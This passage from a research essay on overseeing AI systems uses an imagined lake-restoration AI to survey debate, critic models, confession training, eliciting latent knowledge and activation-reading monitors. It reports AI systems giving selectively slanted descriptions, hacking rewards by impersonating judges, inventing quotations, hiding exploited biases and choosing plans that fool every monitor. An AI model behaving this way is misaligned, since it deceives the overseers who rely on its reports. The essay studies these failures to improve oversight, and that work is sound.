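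The official would have to judge separately whether the plan produces a healthy lake, which the learner needs to know, and which system was more informative, which determines the rewards. If the designers instead rewarded the first system for every yes and the rival for every no, the rival would attack good plans as much as bad ones. Irving and colleagues let both sides choose what to argue for, so a rival may agree with the first system.

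### Why hiding a flaw should be harder than exposing it

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question. A system that hides the loss of 51 species has to keep it hidden in every reply, while its rival only has to mention it once. The rival has a reason to volunteer arguments against the plan, which would ease the informed-oversight problem. If a capable rival looks for an omission and finds none, that is some evidence that the description is complete.

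Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The person may never have thought about passports but can judge that last step. A debate can stay short because it follows only the line of argument that the two sides have chosen as the most contentious.

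The same approach can settle disputes about large quantities. Suppose the first system falsely claims that all 63 native species survive. The rival asks how many survive in each half of the species list and picks a half for which the answer is too high. After at most six steps, the dispute is about one named species, which an engineer can look up. Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge limited to quick checks can verify a single system's answers to problems in a class called NP, but with two perfect debaters the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class researchers believe is much larger.

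The judge must be able to trust whatever evidence the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. They tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and each revealed three pixels to a third program, the judge, which saw nothing else. One side argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. From six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, the honest side won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine false digits would have succeeded. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. For the same reason, a water office would want the first system to commit to its description before the rival responds.

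### Competition between describers

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a single describer could get 60 of 100 plans approved although only 30 deserved it. The same economists later introduced a version with several describers. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends that version to conversations with AI systems.

Suppose that, in the lake example, a rival has the same information as the first system but wants as many refusals as possible. The first system reports only the species count, which leaves 60 plans that each have exactly a 50% chance of being good. The rival can then reveal one of the good plans. Of the other 59, only 29 are good, or 49%, so a rational official rejects them all and approves a single plan. The first system would do better to identify the other 29 good plans. Either side can guarantee exactly 30 approvals by disclosing everything,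 and while any plan remains in doubt, one side gains by disclosing more. In equilibrium, the official knows which 30 plans are good and answers correctly about all 100.

This works because the two describers have opposite goals. If both aimed for approval, neither would have a reason to add to the species count, and the official would still approve 60 plans.

Collina and colleagues work out how varied the describers' aims have to be. Their condition is that some weighted mix of the AI systems' aims comes close to the human's own:

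u(a, y) ≈ w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c

Here u(a, y) is the value to the human of taking action a when the true state of the world is y. Each U is the corresponding value to one AI system, the weights w cannot be negative, and c is a constant. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each of which favours its own company's drugs. Every drug has one manufacturer, so if all the companies take part, the biases cancel and the average of the systems' aims matches the doctor's.

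In the lake example, suppose the official values clear water at 3 and the loss of the native species at −7. One system values them at 5 and 0, and another at 1 and −14, so the average of the systems' values matches the official's even though neither system's values do. Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove that a rational human who consults all the systems does as well as with a perfectly aligned one, provided that a perfectly aligned system could have led the human to the best action. The proof assumes that the systems' designers fix how each will converse, that the human knows this, and that no designer can gain by being the only one to change their choice.

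They also found some evidence that the condition is realistic. They created 100 slightly different AI evaluators by rewording one set of instructions and had them assess 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mix of evaluators matched the original much more closely than any single evaluator did. On opinion polls, mixes of AI models' answers also came closer to real people's answers than individual models' answers did. But adding more systems won't help if they all ignore something the official cares about, because every mix of them will ignore it too.

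### Flaws that neither side can find

A describer might also win with an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that the problem had emerged naturally in experiments.

The loss of 51 species is easy to expose by counting. But suppose the first system claims that the 12 remaining native species will still be there in fifty years, and supports this with 200 linked statements about nutrients, light and breeding, one of which is false. The rival may correctly infer that the conclusion is wrong, because similar lakes have lost such species, but be unable to identify the false statement. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains, it can then only guess. If it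 may challenge only one statement, it will choose a true one 199 times out of 200, and the official will see the challenge fail.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing which side has to find an error. A system called the prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and another called the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick an estimate, state whether it is too high or too low, and debate that part further. If neither system knows which of the 200 statements is false, the estimator can assign each a somewhat lower probability, and the obfuscated argument loses because the prover can't reliably show that any one estimate is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator doesn't need much more computation than the prover to do this.

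Some sound arguments also lose under these rules. A conclusion that requires 200 independent statements to be true is 82% likely if each statement is 99.9% certain, but only 13% likely if each is 99% certain. An honest prover would struggle to show that 99% was too low. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. An earlier version of the main theorem used a faulty definition of stability, which three of the authors found and corrected. The protection against false arguments doesn't require stability, so a lake system under these rules would sometimes fail to get a good plan approved but would seldom win with an obfuscated case for a bad one.

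### How much debate helps judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges faced a problem much like the water official's. They had to choose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one person argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and most were on a university debating team.

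*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the design with AI debaters and with both human and AI judges. Two later studies used factual claims that people could already have opinions about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. The table gives the share of correct judgements. Where it shows two figures for judgements made without help, they are for the consultancy and debate groups before they read any arguments.

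| Task and debaters | Judges | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, human debaters | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 as debater | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, AI debaters selected for persuasiveness | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Stories, AI debaters selected for persuasiveness | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debaters | People | 61% and 63% | 60% | 70% |
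| Science and technology, AI debaters | People | 51% and 41% | 49% | 58% |

Many of the consultancy mistakes resemble the cheerful text about the lake. Michael and colleagues examined the errors that judges made with human consultants. In 52% of them, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Yet consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than pairs of debaters did. A describer can therefore supply plenty of genuine evidence and still mislead if nobody else is also choosing what to quote.

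Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. If that pattern holds, a rival will matter more as describers improve. But a weak rival may contribute little. When GPT-4 debated, it often repeated passages it had already quoted and rarely engaged with its opponent's points, and the people judging it did no better than they did with a consultant.

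Both experiments with stories relied on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct. A water office would need a similar tool that displays entries from the simulation. The debaters in the experiment by Carro and colleagues had no hidden text to quote, which may be one reason judges were still right only 58% of the time after reading a debate.

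Two still earlier studies had found no benefit from short debates about the same kind of stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts how Michael and colleagues explained why their own results differed. Their debates ran until the judge chose to stop, and their judges could ask questions but couldn't read any of the story, whereas the earlier judges could look at it briefly. The lack of access probably mattered most, since Khan and colleagues found that letting judges ask questions made no difference.

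Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also examined cases where the consultant argued for the answer it chose itself, which is closer to how a describer would behave. AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

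Across nine tasks, Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer to argue for. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was much less consistent. Debate helped most judges when they couldn't see the source text, but gave small or no gains when they had the same information as the debaters. Judges who could read the text did best. Most of debate's benefit therefore seems to come from giving judges facts they can't see themselves. This is encouraging for cases where a description leaves out 51 species, but an official who can inspect even part of the simulation should do that too.

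### Persuasion when an opponent can reply

Competing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out in experiments on political opinion, but an opponent doesn't neutralise every persuasive technique. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. Both sides drew on the same facts, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most debates, the researchers had changed one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, such as a tendency to trust longer answers or technical language. The changes moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers had kept only changes that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so arbitrary jargon would probably have less effect.

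Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In a disambiguation query, the system that asks would naturally speak first, which could give a misleading description an advantage over its correction. The evidence for an order effect is weak, because the experiment used only four stories and kept the speaking order the same within each one. The two stories in which the truth came first may have been easier. Showing officials the two accounts in random order would be easy and would guard against the effect if it is real.

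A panel of officials might judge a debate better than one official would. Carro and colleagues combined judges' individual verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, and the vote's accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. Such a vote differs from averaging the answers of 185 officials who have all read the same cheerful text, because each voter has also read a reply.

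Replacing the officials with AI judges looks riskier. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%. Most other models showed no significant change.

### Critics that reply once

A single objection may achieve most of what a full debate does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved programming or logic problems, another said whether it agreed with each solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In three of the five combinations of models, the score was 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than under consultancy, which has no critic. In the other two, adding the critic made no difference.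 Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but both conditions plausibly apply to the lake case too. A rival that understands the simulation no better than the official has little to add. An official who treats the rival's objection as one more opinion may ignore it, so the objection should cite an entry that someone can look up.

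Elasky and colleagues also describe earlier studies, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024, in which criticism written by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. The criticism sometimes described problems that did not exist. In the 2022 study, larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

A critic may recognise a flaw but fail to convince others of it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on solutions to mathematical problems, using the correct answers to set its reward. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing a weaker AI judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts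 too noisy. A rival that detects the loss of 51 species could have similar trouble with an official who has already accepted the cheerful text.

In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained a solver and a critic together, without using the correct answers. A solver trained without a critic learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 73%. With the critic, accuracy reached about 75% and stayed near that level as training continued.

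The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it won almost every contest by writing at great length, and when the judge was especially weak it invented quotations from the solver. Telling it to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its reward increased whenever the solver's fell. Limiting its criticism to at most 150 words kept the contest balanced but left the critic little room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will lead to exploitation of the judge unless designers restrict the players. A rival describer trained this way could learn to object to honest descriptions, and an official who heard objections to every plan might start ignoring them.

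### One model on both sides

In that training experiment, one model played both the solver and the critic, and Carro and colleagues also used one model for both debaters. This keeps the sides equally strong, because a much stronger liar could make claims that its opponent can't refute. But two copies of a model are likely to overlook the same things. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of missing the lost species. Both would miss them 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together, in which case the rival would add nothing.

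Using different models may help less than hoped. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three small AI models that voted on whether answers were correct. The best panel, which combined two Phi models with a Qwen model, was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes. These models were judging answers rather than looking for omissions, so the result is only weak evidence that rival describers might miss the same facts. A water office could measure this directly by removing important facts from descriptions of simulated lakes and counting how often the first system and its rival both missed the omission.

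Two copies might also cooperate. Irving and colleagues insist that one side's gain must be the other's loss, because if both sides can win at once, they may support each other with false statements that sound consistent. That rule removes the reward for colluding, but it might not be enough if both copies had acquired an aim of their own, such as clear water, that influenced them more than winning did. The rival could then lose deliberately by raising a trivial objection.

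In a related test in their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. Training overrode the solver's instruction, apparently because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win. The critic kept inventing flaws, but the solver's accuracy still rose to about the usual level. The researchers describe this as a relatively mild test and leave the study of misaligned behaviour learned in training to later work.

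### The answer only the respondent has

All these experiments score judges against an answer the researchers already have. Nobody can score an official's reply to a disambiguation query this way.

Debate can still check the description. A rival system that can read the simulation and prove what it found would have a good chance of showing whether 51 native species disappear in it. But neither system can reveal what the official meant, because the simulation doesn't contain that information.

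Michael and colleagues encountered a mild form of this difficulty. Some of their questions were ambiguous, so the debates depended on what the question's writer had in mind. The writer had already marked one answer as correct, so the judges had a definite answer to look for. Michael and colleagues point out that the answer for a real user would depend on the user's situation, reasons and values, which the debaters would have to infer or ask about. The debaters might also persuade the user to accept a framing of the question that leads to an answer against the user's interests.

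Suppose both systems agree on every number about the lake. One argues that the office's budget is for water quality, so "healthy" must mean clear. The other argues that restoring a lake means bringing back what used to live there. An official who had never separated the two goals may accept whichever argument is better worded, and the learner will then record that answer as what the official meant all along. Irving and colleagues concede that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. The 2026 training study raises a similar concern, that an AI judge may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when they involve value judgements.

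The formal guarantees do not resolve this, because the proofs about debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. If the question is what the official intended, that assumption would make the official's answer right by definition, even if the debaters had talked the official into it.

A designer could limit the debaters' influence by having the official write down what makes a lake healthy before either system speaks, and by restricting both systems to facts from the simulation. Choosing the rival's reward would still be difficult. If the rival earned a reward whenever it changed the official's answer, it would gain as much from using a loaded phrase as from supplying a missing fact. If it earned a reward for every true fact it added, it could hide the 51 species among hundreds of irrelevant measurements.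 Rewarding only the relevant facts would require knowing the official's goal.

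## Separate rewards for candour, outside explainers and reading a model's internal activity

Since a rival is so hard to reward well, it may be easier to do without one and change the first system's reward for its description.

### One reward for the plan, another for the report

When approval and informativeness are added into a single reward, an honest report that lowers approval must add at least as much informativeness to avoid reducing the total. Christiano considered separating the two. Training computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to increase its reward. A designer could use a gradient computed from approval to train only the choice of action, and another computed from informativeness to train only the report. Lowering the action's score would then not count against the report.

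The split works well with the invented scores for the copied novel. Once A has copied a novel, a report earns 1 for disclosing the copying and 0 for concealing it, so training favours disclosure. The expected approval score for a copied novel is then only 0.2, compared with 0.7 for an original one, so A writes original novels and nobody has to find the right weight λ.

Christiano had doubts about the idea, and it has some clear problems. Approval still shapes the plans, so training favours any plan whose faults the reports miss. If the lake system's reports always mention lost fish but rarely mention lost insects, plans that sacrifice insects will score better than they should, and the system will propose more of them. The action and the report also come from largely the same weights, so training for approval can damage abilities that the reports depend on. Finally, somebody still has to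 score the reports, and an official who can't read the simulation can't tell an informative report from one that only seems informative. Designers would therefore have to train on cases where they already know what happened.

### Confessions

In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI published a version of this for language models. As *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes it, the model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. The models seldom misbehaved without confessing.

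That is the error a water office would worry about most. But a confession about misbehaviour might not cover the cheerful text. If the system was told to describe the plan accurately in three sentences, it could honestly report that it had complied. The office would have to ask a more specific question, such as which omitted facts might have changed the official's answer. To answer that, the system would need some idea of what the official cares about.

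When training does not reward a model for reporting candidly on its own work, its candour depends largely on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The models first learned from examples to admit failed attempts, and were then rewarded only for success. Across 20 repetitions of the same training, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Six runs that differed only in how the computer grouped its arithmetic, which changes the rounding errors, ended with admission rates between 19% and 85%.

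Training for success did not consistently teach these models to hide their failures. The average admission rate fell from 68% to 63%, but half the runs ended above the starting rate. So a water office could test one version of a system, find it candid, retrain it in the same way and get a much less candid one that plans equally well. Feng and colleagues found the same instability in larger models, although those models' success rates also varied more.

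Penalising the model for drifting from its original habits after a failed attempt made its behaviour steadier, but somewhat lowered the smallest models' success rate. Clear rules also helped in a related test with the phrase "Thanks for the question." Without a rule for when to use the phrase, the model never used it in some runs and used it in 90% of answers in others. When a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use it, the model followed the rule perfectly to the end of training in 19 of 20 runs. This suggests requiring a report with every query instead of leaving the system to decide when it has something to admit.

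A reward for admitting faults could also produce false admissions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), student models learn to imitate teacher models with deliberately implanted flaws, then answer questions that invite a confession. One control student, whose teacher had no implanted flaw, still "confessed" to specific goals, mostly about maximising engagement and collecting data. The details depended largely on the question. An official who was told of an invented fault would reject a good plan, and the learner might then delete the right goal. The reward therefore has to penalise false confessions as well as missing ones.

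Anthropic already uses a form of separate reporting to detect misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes adding a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, which prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. On Claude Fable 5, these reports flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. But the reports are mainly about what users are doing, so the model has less to hide than it would if it were reporting on its own slanted description. The 78% also measures agreement with another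 AI system, so it doesn't account for harms that both missed.

### A describer from outside

A water office could instead have a different model describe the lake, one whose reward doesn't depend on the official's answer. Unlike a rival in a debate, this model has no incentive to exaggerate in either direction. It would have to read the simulation itself, which is feasible if an engineer has labelled the variables.

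The outsider's job is harder if the system predicts the lake's future with a neural network it trained itself, because the outsider would then have to work from the network's internal states. Christiano objects that these representations serve the system's own task, not the outsider's. A network trained to predict water chemistry might represent the lake's animals only by how much they eat and excrete. If the newcomers eat and excrete what the natives did, the network may have nothing inside it that corresponds to "native". An outsider would have to learn how the network represents lakes before it could describe this one, and might need to be nearly as capable as the system it was meant to check.

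Dietz and colleagues tried to get around this by putting the describer inside the model. They trained a small set of extra weights that switches on only after the model has answered, to review the answer. The reviewer shares nearly all of the model's knowledge but can't affect the answer it reviews.

They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit fictional biases in reward models and to deny doing so. One of these biases was a supposed preference for answers that mention countries' populations. Because the biases are invented, nobody can recognise them from ordinary knowledge of what raters like.

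| Reviewer | Answers with a hidden bias detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked directly | 0% | 100% |
| Outside model, ordinary Llama 3.3 | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Reviewer inside the model | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The gap between the two lower rows overstates the benefit of being inside, because the inside reviewer had been trained to write reviews and the outside model had not. It is also unclear which kind of inside knowledge helped. In the best version, the extra weights were active while the reviewer reread the conversation, so the internal states it used differed slightly from the original ones. A version that preserved the original states exactly was less accurate overall. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from what the model had learned about the biases, and less from a record of its computations as it wrote each answer.

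Half of the answers in the test had a hidden bias. If only 1% of lake descriptions were slanted, the same reviewer would flag about 97 slanted descriptions and 465 honest ones out of every 10,000. Someone would have to check every flagged description, and only about one in six would be slanted.

### The guarded vault

Training a describer also requires examples of good descriptions, and a person who can't see the case has trouble supplying them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) makes this problem precise with an imaginary vault.

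Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling a building full of machinery too complicated for its owners to operate. The system contains a predictor that takes a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show. People judge the forecast videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos look good to them. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But if the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond *because* a thief will tamper with the camera, its computation must represent the tampering somewhere. The researchers want to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

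The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple scenarios where people are sure of the right answers, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's model of the world and puts them into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and converts it to "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

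The same two reporters could describe the lake. Suppose the official sees only a summary screen showing the water's clarity and the number of species, and each reporter has to say whether the native species survive.

| Plan | What the predictor computes | Direct translator | Human simulator | Official's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove some weeds from a pond | All natives survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
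| Drain the pond | All natives die | No | No | No |
| Clear the lake and restock it to 63 species | 12 of 63 natives survive | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training data contain only plans like the ones for the pond, the two reporters give identical answers and score equally well, so more data of the same kind won't help. Adding the lake plan favours the human simulator, because the official labels the plan wrongly and the simulator reproduces the mistake. If the official mislabelled 20 of 1,000 training examples, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 980.

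The problem of candidate goals also applies to the describer. "Say what is true" and "say what the official would believe" both fit the examples, and a KWIK learner would find a case where they disagree and ask the official. But they disagree only where the official is wrong, so the official's answer would rule out "say what is true". Asking a person can separate "clear water" from "native species" if the person knows about the species, but it can separate these two ways of reporting only if the person has some other way of finding out the truth.

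Designers can sometimes arrange that by simulating lakes whose outcomes they know, showing the reporter the same screen the official would see, and labelling the cases correctly. Dietz and colleagues did something similar. The AI model that wrote their training reviews saw how the target model answered with and without instructions that encouraged bad behaviour, so it had information that a reader of one answer would lack. Their reviewer then reported fictional biases absent from its training data, which is encouraging because a direct translator would do the same. However, a reporter could still learn to say what a well-informed engineer would believe, and it would then be wrong whenever a lake fooled the engineers.

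Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer datasets and argue that each could fail in this way. They deliberately set a severe standard, rejecting any training method for which they can describe one plausible failure. They also think it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the predictor already contains an understanding of the situation. Their argument shows that labels alone can't guarantee an honest reporter, but it leaves open how often training would produce one anyway.

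### Turning internal activity into text

Researchers have since built tools that put a model's internal states into words. As a language model processes text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which changes from layer to layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an early tool called the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into words, to an activation from partway through the model. This shows which words the model rates as most likely at that point. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work on a lens that more reliably identifies the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning.

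These lenses produce single words, but newer tools write sentences. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trains an explainer model to answer questions about a target model, such as what information a given activation represents. The explainer learns to reproduce answers that a separate procedure has already worked out, so the method works only for questions that researchers can already answer by other means.

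Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for answers. They train two copies of the target model together. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other, which sees only the text, tries to reconstruct the activation. As Anthropic explains in a summary for general readers, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers count an explanation as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. With h for the activation, ĥ for the reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation, the score is

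1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

A text scores 0 if it is no more useful than guessing the average, and 1 if it allows a perfect reconstruction. Training the pair on ordinary summaries of text first brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reduces the vault problem because no official grades the text, so training doesn't directly reward saying what an official would believe. But the score measures how much of the activation's variation the text preserves, not how important that part is. The information about the loss of 51 species could easily be in the 20–40% that the text doesn't preserve.

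Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the texts reflect the model's internal activity. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the text already mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbits in the text to mice, converted the edited text back into an activation and used the difference to adjust the model. About half the time, the model then ended its line with something about a mouse or a house.

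They also tested the tool on a model with a hidden aim of exploiting fictional biases, much like the one that Dietz and colleagues used. An AI agent had to discover why the model behaved as it did. With the text tool, the agent could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, versions of the tool that read a later layer produced text that mentioned individual biases but not the idea of a reward model that connected them.

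Another of their cases closely resembles a misleading description. Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculation tool whose output the user couldn't see. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict without planning to deceive. Another method of tracing the computation supported their account of where the 491 came from.

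A water office could use the same approach to investigate why a description was slanted. If the texts mentioned lost species while the system wrote "a stable community of 63 species", the fact was available and the system left it out. If they also mentioned how the official would react, that would suggest the system was writing for approval. If neither appeared, the office would learn little, because the tool might have missed them.

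### Good on themes, poor on numbers

The texts often contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the texts' claims about the input against the input itself and found them more reliable on general themes than on details. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, the tool might name a specific source that isn't in the passage. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

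This weakness matters in the lake case, where the candidate goals differ because of a single number. The tool might correctly indicate that the system is representing a change in species but give a made-up figure for it. An engineer could still use the tool to decide where to look in the simulation, but the official shouldn't receive its text as a description of the plan.

Asking the tool specific questions doesn't solve this, because the engineer's wording can also affect the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some versions of the tool to answer questions about an activation, and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10% in either direction. These versions also gave confident but invented answers, which were harder to recognise because they fitted the question.

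Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the past year has shifted towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor by reading its output. Anthropic now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The British government's AI Security Institute similarly warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

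### Several descriptions of one lake

None of these methods is reliable enough to replace the system's own description, but they fail in different ways, so a water office could use them together. As suggested earlier, it could send different texts to different officials and leave the query unresolved if the answers vary with the text, but the texts would now come from several writers who don't see one another's work. None of these researchers tested this check, which is inferred from the experiments on framing and the methods above. In the closest parallel, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens.

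Suppose the lake system writes one description, another company's model writes a second after reading the simulation, and an engineer writes a third using hints from an activation-reading tool. Forty officials read each description. The following counts are invented.

| Description | Officials who approve, first round | Officials who approve, second round |
|---|---|---|
| The lake system's own | 33 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
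| Another company's model | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| An engineer | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

In the first round, 51 of 120 officials approve. A majority vote would reject the plan, but only because two of the three texts happened to mention the lost species. If two had been cheerful, the majority would probably have approved it. The difference between the rows is more useful than the vote. It is far too large to be chance, so someone compares the texts and finds the 51 lost species, which the engineer confirms in the simulation. All three writers then add the number to their descriptions, and 120 new officials read them.

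In the second round, the text no longer makes a noticeable difference, but 28 officials still approve, so the remaining disagreement is between the officials themselves. Some may think a healthy lake means clear water, and improving the text won't change that. Whoever is responsible for the lake has to decide whose view counts.

If all three texts had given the same facts and the answers had still varied, the wording would probably have been the cause, and the office would have had to treat whatever it decided next as a new decision.

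### What the check costs

Most water offices don't have 240 officials available. A smaller version uses three officials, gives each a different text, and accepts only a unanimous answer. With the earlier figures, an official approves 90% of the time after reading the cheerful text and 20% of the time after reading a blunt one. If one of the three texts is cheerful and the other two are blunt, all three officials approve only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.6%, of the time. They all refuse 6.4% of the time, and the other 90% of queries remain unresolved.

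The check causes delays even when none of the texts is misleading. With three blunt texts, the officials all refuse 51% of the time and all approve about 1% of the time. The other 48% of queries remain unresolved only because people disagree. If the system has to wait whenever this happens, its operators will be tempted to drop the check.

Any describer can also leave a query unresolved by writing an odd enough description, so a badly written description can block a good plan as effectively as a slanted one. A system that preferred the lake as it is would gain from confusion. The office should therefore choose the describers itself and reward none of them for the outcome. It also needs a rule for what to do while a query is unresolved, ideally one that keeps both options open. Leaving the lake alone for a season would usually do that, unless the algae were about to kill the fish.

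The check also does nothing about which case the system raises, so the system could still ask only about the milder plan.

### A fact missing from every version

The most serious weakness is that the describers can all leave out the same thing. Suppose a plan keeps all the native species and clears the water, but leaves the fish unsafe to eat. None of the three describers thinks of the villages that depend on the fish, and 36, 35 and 37 officials out of 40 approve the plan. Because the answers agree almost perfectly, the learner accepts them.

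Adding describers reduces this risk less than it seems to. If three describers each miss an important fault 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one faulty plan in a thousand. But a system that searches for plans that will win approval could expect to find about five such plans among 5,000 bad ones, and it would tend to choose those because they would look best. Christiano and colleagues make the same objection to protecting the vault with more cameras. They think independent sensors are worth having, but that a sufficiently sophisticated plan could fool all of them, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own system.

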